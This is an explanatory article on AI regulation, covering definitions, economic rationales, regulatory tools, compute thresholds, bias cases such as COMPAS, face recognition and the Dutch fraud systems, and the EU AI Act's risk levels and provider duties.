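# Regulation of artificial intelligence: why governments took it up in the 2020s and the main approaches

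## What AI regulation is and what tools it uses

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws and public policies that govern how organizations build, sell and use AI. Some of these laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, deal only with AI. Others are older laws on discrimination, privacy or product safety that courts and agencies also apply to AI. Governments also issue guidance and collect pledges from companies, but there is no legal penalty for ignoring the guidance or breaking a pledge.

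AI-specific law is recent. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly counts in its AI Index. Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, and the last row comes from the *Policy and Governance* page of the 2025 edition.

| What the AI Index counts | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed in G20 countries | 0 in 2016 | 11 in 2025 |
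| AI laws passed by US states | fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023 |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 |

Mentions of AI in legislatures grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024. In the US Congress, the sharpest rise came after 2022, once chatbots had reached the general public. Congress heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025.

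These counts of AI laws are rough. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the G20 series with a warning that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. Totals also differ between trackers. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai, lists 99 state laws for 2024 and 144 for 2025, an increase of 45, while Stanford lists 131 and 150, an increase of 19.

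### Defining AI in a statute

A law has to state what it covers, and "AI" is a poor term for doing so. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) tested existing definitions of AI against six requirements. A legal definition should cover everything that needs regulation and nothing else. It should also be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. The existing definitions clearly met only the flexibility requirement. If AI means a system that achieves goals, the law covers a program that plays games, which hardly needs regulation, but misses a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Definitions that refer to human intelligence replace one unclear term with another. Schuett advised legislators to drop the term "AI" and name the source of the risk: a technique, an application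 such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving objects in the physical world.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI through a list of programming techniques, and *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the list covered almost all software. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system mainly as a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to produce a result, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer does this, but a payroll program that applies a tax formula typed in by a programmer does not. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*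 shows.

The definition still leaves borderline cases. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts seven elements in it, including autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and they contain no full list of AI systems because the variety is too great. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that developers and affected people still could not tell what the law covers. Canada's AI bill regulated "high-impact systems" but left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists this gap among the reasons the bill stalled and failed.

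A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The model is the trained core of a chatbot, and the chatbot itself is an AI system built on top of it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

The EU Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work rather than privately.

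Two hypothetical products make it easier to compare different countries' laws. The first is a hiring tool that ranks job applications. The software firm that sells it is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The applicants are neither, although a bad ranking hurts them most. The second product, the example model, is a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text and offers it to the public as a chatbot. If the software firm builds its hiring tool on the example model, the model's developer, the software firm and the employer are all involved when an applicant is rejected.

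### Why governments regulate

The usual economic case for regulation is that a market left to itself produces too little safety. One reason is that a product may harm people who neither made it nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, and the developer has little financial reason to prevent it.

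Buyers may also be unable to judge what they buy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects this to the "lemons problem", which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. The seller of a hiring tool knows how carefully it tested the tool for bias, but the employer doesn't, so the employer will pay only what a tool of average quality is worth. A seller that spent more on testing cannot recover the money, so it cuts the testing or leaves the market, and average quality drops further. The standard remedies are disclosure, certification and warranties, which let a careful seller prove that its tool is better, though disclosure works only if somebody reads it.

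Competition can also discourage safety testing, because a developer that delays a release to test more risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Developers might all prefer that everyone test, yet each loses by testing alone. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to drug companies, which also compete hard to be first but rarely cut safety tests, because a regulator can refuse the drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. Most AI products face no comparable approval process. Governments can face the same problem as companies when each fears that strict rules will let another country take the lead.

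A market failure does not prove that a regulator will do better. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites an objection to these reasons from the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often serves the firms it covers and not the public. The AI industry's share of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This increase is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because companies also hold much of the technical knowledge that legislators need.

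Regulation is also difficult because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. ChatGPT appeared after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but before the Act entered into force in 2024. Legislators can keep a statute general and leave the details to guidelines, which officials can revise quickly, but this creates uncertainty like that over the definition of an AI system.

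### The tools

Some regulatory tools apply before a product is released (ex ante duties), and others apply after harm has happened (ex post rules).

A ban is the strictest ex ante tool. For example, the EU now prohibits AI practices that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The prohibition has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

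Governments can require a public body to approve a product before it reaches users. Medicines need this approval, but AI products seldom do. China comes closer than most countries to requiring it for AI. Under a trial guideline of April 2026, government departments there organize a mandatory expert review of high-risk AI activities, such as those involving systems that can influence public opinion, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

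Documentation and testing requirements leave more of the work to the company. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system must go through a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the law's requirements. The hiring tool counts as high-risk because it is used in employment, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties.

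Disclosure rules inform users or the public. Utah, for instance, requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Incident reporting informs the authorities after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of large models to report safety incidents. Such duties can be broad. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

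Liability is the main tool that applies after harm has occurred. A person harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation under ordinary tort or contract law, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether this works for general-purpose AI. A job applicant who suspects that an AI hiring tool discriminated must first confirm that the employer used one, then show what in its design caused the rejection. The employer can blame the software firm, and the software firm can blame the developer of the underlying model.

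Voluntary pledges rely on companies to act without legal compulsion. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to specific safeguards if a model develops a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps its commitments, because there is no standard external audit. A study of earlier pledges found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

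Such pledges are soft law, along with principles and official guidance. Hard law is binding, and a court or agency can enforce it. The boundary is not always sharp. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they meet binding duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that does not adhere to the code must show in another way that it complies and may receive more requests for information.

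Laws also differ in breadth. Horizontal rules cover AI in all fields. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Sectoral rules cover one field, such as medicine or credit. They suit the hiring tool well, because employment law already forbids discrimination and California has applied that law to AI-assisted hiring decisions. They work poorly for the example model, which may draft contracts, tutor children and answer medical questions. No single agency sees all of these uses, and one fault in the model can spread to every product that depends on it.

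### Measuring a model by its training

A law can define a hiring tool by its use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so some laws place extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a training compute threshold.

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs text through the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers call them floating-point operations, or FLOP, and estimate the total as

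C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the factor of six: for each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. For the example model,

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

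Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a close real counterpart, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens by the figures in *AdditiveLLM* (2025).

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives the same formula and a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One worked example assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the example model. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in either direction, so if a developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25.

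Providers must also decide which computation to count. If a company generates 100 private samples of artificial text and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count computation used for safety tests or failed experiments.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula means the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, as many as the example model, but uses only 13 billion at a time. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one twenty-seventh of the example model's total.

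## 2016 to 2020: documented harms and the first ethical principles

Lawmakers first worried about AI because of software that scored or identified people, several years before chatbots reached the public. Between 2016 and 2019, journalists, academic researchers and a US government laboratory tested such software and found that its errors affected some groups more than others. Dutch government agencies used similar software to look for fraud among benefit recipients. Most governments and companies responded with ethical principles, and only a few with binding rules.

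### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A defendant answers a questionnaire when booked into jail, and the program produces risk scores from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The news organization ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and had full two-year records for 7,214 people. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low and anything higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

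| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 out of 1,795 had received a higher score. This false positive rate was nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had received a low score, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

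Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed this. It pointed out that about the same share of higher-scoring defendants reoffended in both groups (the score's positive predictive value), so a higher score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS had nearly equal predictive values for the two groups but unequal error rates, even with a stricter cutoff of 7.

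Chouldechova also showed why this happens. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these together gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

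FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, and half of the first group reoffends but only 30 percent of the second. In both groups, the program flags 60 percent of the reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4), and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6). In the first group, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500 people, or 40 percent. In the second, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, about 17 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

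In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, at the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together, the difference in base rates would still have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That gap of about 16 points is most of the gap ProPublica reported.

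The base rates are disputable because ProPublica could count arrests but not crimes. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rate for Black defendants is too high, and a program can look accurate because it predicts arrests well. A program's errors can also do harm even when its predictive value is equal for both groups. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is 12 months longer, then at ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

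When base rates differ, no realistic program can equalize all three rates, so a law cannot simply demand "no bias". For the hiring tool from the previous section, a law could require that a high ranking predict job success equally well for men and women, or that qualified men and qualified women face the same risk of rejection. It could also require the tool to recommend equal shares of male and female applicants, a measure that Chouldechova considers better suited to employment than to criminal justice. If the employer's records show different success rates for men and women, a tool that passes one of these tests will usually fail another. If a statute forbids bias without naming a measure, the software firm will choose one, and later perhaps a court will.

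### Errors in face analysis and face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80 and 86 percent), so good results on them revealed little about how well a program worked on darker-skinned people. The researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped these into lighter and darker. They then ran programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits in April and May 2017.

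| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 percent, would have missed these differences. The European portraits were generally sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality could explain the pattern. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality, and found the same pattern. All errors by Microsoft's system on these portraits involved darker-skinned women.

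Critics of police face recognition often cited these results, although guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognizing who the person is. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) made this point and tested recognition directly. For the study, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

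The rate of false positives, in which the system matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

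The harm from a false positive in face recognition depends on the use. On a locked phone, it lets a stranger in. When police search a database for a suspect, it can lead to a false accusation. NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, according to a summary reposted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019).

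The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, replied that the absolute error rates were low. Only four of the 116 algorithms that NIST tested on one set of mugshots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group. Low rates are reassuring for a single comparison at a door, but less so for a large search. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, checking a photograph against 1.6 million others would produce about 16 false matches, or about 160 for a group with ten times the error rate.

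NIST also found that some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups when searching a database. Better technology can therefore reduce this disparity, but the conflict between fairness measures in COMPAS remains as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A legislator could reasonably require face recognition vendors to test their algorithms on each group and meet a minimum standard.

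San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, seven months before NIST published its results. Oakland followed later that year and Boston in 2020. Inaccuracy was only part of the argument for these bans, since a perfectly accurate system would make it even easier for police to track people.

### Fraud detection by the Dutch government

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more damage than any of the errors measured in these tests. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 percent for low-income households. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find incorrect applications. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. Dutch citizenship was one of its inputs, and applicants without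 it received higher scores.

A high score led the authorities to suspend payments and open an investigation. The civil servant who investigated could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which information was wrong often received no answer. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to demand all past benefits back, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If the authorities had labeled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in installments. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to demand repayment whether or not the accusations were correct.

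The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and people with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately. Four government advisory councils had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. By June of that year, 42,000 people had come forward as victims.

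Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Harsh repayment rules, the lack of explanations and officials' refusal to listen to warnings caused much of the harm, and a law covering only AI would have left most of these problems in place. The model made matters worse by casting suspicion on foreigners without showing why. Amnesty International found that the authorities had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it.

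A separate Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), led to one of the first court rulings against government use of such software. SyRI could combine 17 categories of personal data from several public bodies, including work, tax and housing records. It assigned points for signs of possible fraud and flagged people whose total passed a cutoff. After analysts reviewed a case, the ministry could file a risk report on the person and keep it for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to notify that person. Civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals sued the state.

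In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a strong enough reason to process personal data. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behavior to it, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. Because the state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The claimants therefore won without proving that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

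They had also relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The court found that a risk report had such a significant effect, but it didn't decide whether SyRI broke Article 22. The word "entirely" weakens the rule. If the hiring tool rejects applicants on its own, Article 22 applies unless there is an exception. But if a recruiter looks at the ranking before rejecting them, the employer can argue that a human made the decision. The childcare case shows that such a review may be of little use when the reviewer cannot see the reasons for a score.

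Similar systems remained in use elsewhere. Amnesty International criticized a Danish model that used nationality to look for people who had moved abroad while still receiving benefits. Amnesty reported that 90 percent of the cases opened because of the model did not involve fraud (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

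### Principles without penalties

While these cases were unfolding, companies, governments and professional bodies published many ethical guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88 percent of which were published after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

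Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The documents also agreed less than these counts suggest, because the same words had different meanings in different documents. Transparency, for example, could mean publishing source code or telling people that they were dealing with AI. Data protection offices and nonprofit groups tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Such differences matter because Northpointe and ProPublica, for example, could both have signed a pledge of fairness and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair.

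The most influential set of principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Its council adopted a recommendation on AI on May 22, 2019, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it the following month, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The recommendation contains five principles, as listed by Digital Policy Alert: AI should contribute to sustainable growth that benefits everyone; it should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; it should be open to explanation; it should work safely and securely; and the organizations behind it should be accountable. Five further recommendations are addressed to governments, and none of the text is legally binding. In May 2024 the OECD revised it in response to general-purpose and generative AI, adding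 more on privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information. By then it had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, extended such principles to more countries. Its 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance and that governments should assess the ethical effects of AI systems, but it too carries no penalties.

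Critics charged that companies favored principles because they hoped to avoid regulation, an objection that Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019. The Dutch cases support the weaker claim that principles did little to restrain anyone. The Netherlands belongs to the OECD, yet the court that struck down the SyRI legislation did so under a binding human rights treaty. Jobin and colleagues, however, surveyed the contents of guidelines and did not measure whether organizations changed their behavior after adopting them. Some institutions tried to make principles more practical. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists procurement guidelines from the World Economic Forum and guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator.

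Defenders of the principles can cite later laws as evidence of their influence. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The EU's AI Act adopted nearly the same wording, including the idea that a system "infers" how to produce its results. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had called for human oversight, technical robustness and good data governance, and the Act made these duties for providers of high-risk systems. UNESCO's influence is harder to establish, because the Commission had already proposed a ban on social scoring in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text.

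Legislators borrowed a shared vocabulary and a list of topics from the principles. This is not evidence that the principles protected people before the laws took effect, and the EU has since postponed many of the duties based on them. Some countries still rely mainly on principles. The European Commission moved toward binding rules in a White Paper in February 2020, the same month as the SyRI judgment.

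## 2020 to 2024: the European Union writes a law graded by risk

In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI only. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where serious harm was likely, such as health care or transport, and its particular use there was also risky. The Commission made an exception for hiring software, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha (2025) contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators were producing.

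The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, then had to approve it. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023, according to European Sources Online. Police use of face recognition was among the hardest disputes. Parliament wanted to ban live face recognition in public places, but governments insisted on exceptions for the police, which the final text includes. Parliament did secure a longer list of prohibited practices and a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The negotiators also added a chapter on general-purpose models.

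Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on May 21. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages.

### The product-safety model

The Act follows the method the EU uses for toys, machinery and medical devices. The legislature sets general requirements, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, which allows it to sell the product throughout the EU. An independent testing organization, called a notified body, must also check some riskier products before sale. National market surveillance authorities can inspect products later and order recalls.

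Under this model, most duties fall on the provider and apply before the sale. They depend on the intended purpose the provider specifies for the system, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Foreign companies must comply too. The law applies to a Canadian software firm that sells its hiring tool in the EU, and also to one that sells only in Canada if a customer there uses the tool's rankings to fill jobs in France.

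The model suits harms that a laboratory can measure, such as too much lead in a toy, better than it suits unfair treatment. Whether a ranking of job applicants is fair depends on the measure of fairness used, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, and the Act does not specify one. Product-safety law also gives few rights to the people a product affects. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain what role a high-risk system played in the decision. The Act creates no right to compensation, so an applicant who wants damages must sue under other laws.

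### The levels of risk

| Level | Example from the workplace | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that infers employees' emotions from their faces | No sale or use, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk | The hiring tool | Testing, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Disclosure duties | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
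| No specific duties | A spam filter | Free to sell and use |

The levels can overlap. A hiring tool that interviews applicants by chat has to meet both the high-risk requirements and the disclosure duties.

**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 of the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm;
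- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that are likely to cause such harm;
- scoring people on their behavior or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
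- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits;
- identifying people in public spaces in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions.

These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Most contain conditions that narrow them considerably, and *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 5's restrictive scope as limited. For instance, the ban on crime prediction would probably not cover a program like COMPAS if officials combined its score with verifiable facts about a crime. It would more likely count as high-risk.

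The exceptions for real-time identification are the most detailed. Police may use it to look for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first pass a law that allows this. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results.

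The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 added a ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material that treats providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce it.

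An AI system can be classed as high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must fall under one of the laws listed in Annex I and need an independent check before sale. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* counts 20 such laws, including those on toys, machinery and medical devices. In 2026 the EU narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software intended only for convenience or better performance.

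A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Dutch childcare model would fall under benefits. In recruitment, the list covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

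Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The European Commission's *Article 6* text requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system.

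The European Commission had until February 2, 2026, to publish guidelines with examples, but it released only drafts, on May 19, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In the Commission's examples, a program that schedules interviews or confirms an applicant's professional license is exempt. Software that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category.

**Disclosure duties.** Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed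 it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The developer of the example model would therefore have to identify its chatbot as AI and mark its output.

**Other uses.** Most AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, belong to none of these groups. Their providers and deployers have only a general duty, which was originally to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In 2026 the EU weakened this to a duty to support the development of that knowledge.

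### The hiring tool: duties of the software firm

The software firm must first classify its tool. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because recruiters rely heavily on the ranking. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. The Act is stricter here than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions.

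The firm then has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Requirement | What the software firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Test whether the tool ranks people with career breaks too low |
| 10. Data governance | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Check whether past hiring records include enough women in senior jobs |
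| 11. Technical documentation | Describe the design, testing and performance before sale | Prepare a file from which an authority can judge compliance |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Make it possible to trace which version ranked an applicant |
| 13. Information for deployers | Provide instructions that cover accuracy, limits and proper use | Warn employers about jobs for which the ranking is unreliable |
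| 14. Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters disregard a ranking and warn them against trusting it too much |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Stop applicants from raising their rank with hidden text in a CV |

Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, so the firm chooses which measure of fairness its tool should meet. To test for ethnic bias, the firm may also need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards, and the 2026 amendment extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

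The next step is the conformity assessment, which the firm carries out itself for employment software. It checks its quality management system and technical file against the Act, signs the EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance, report serious incidents and correct or withdraw the tool if it does not comply.

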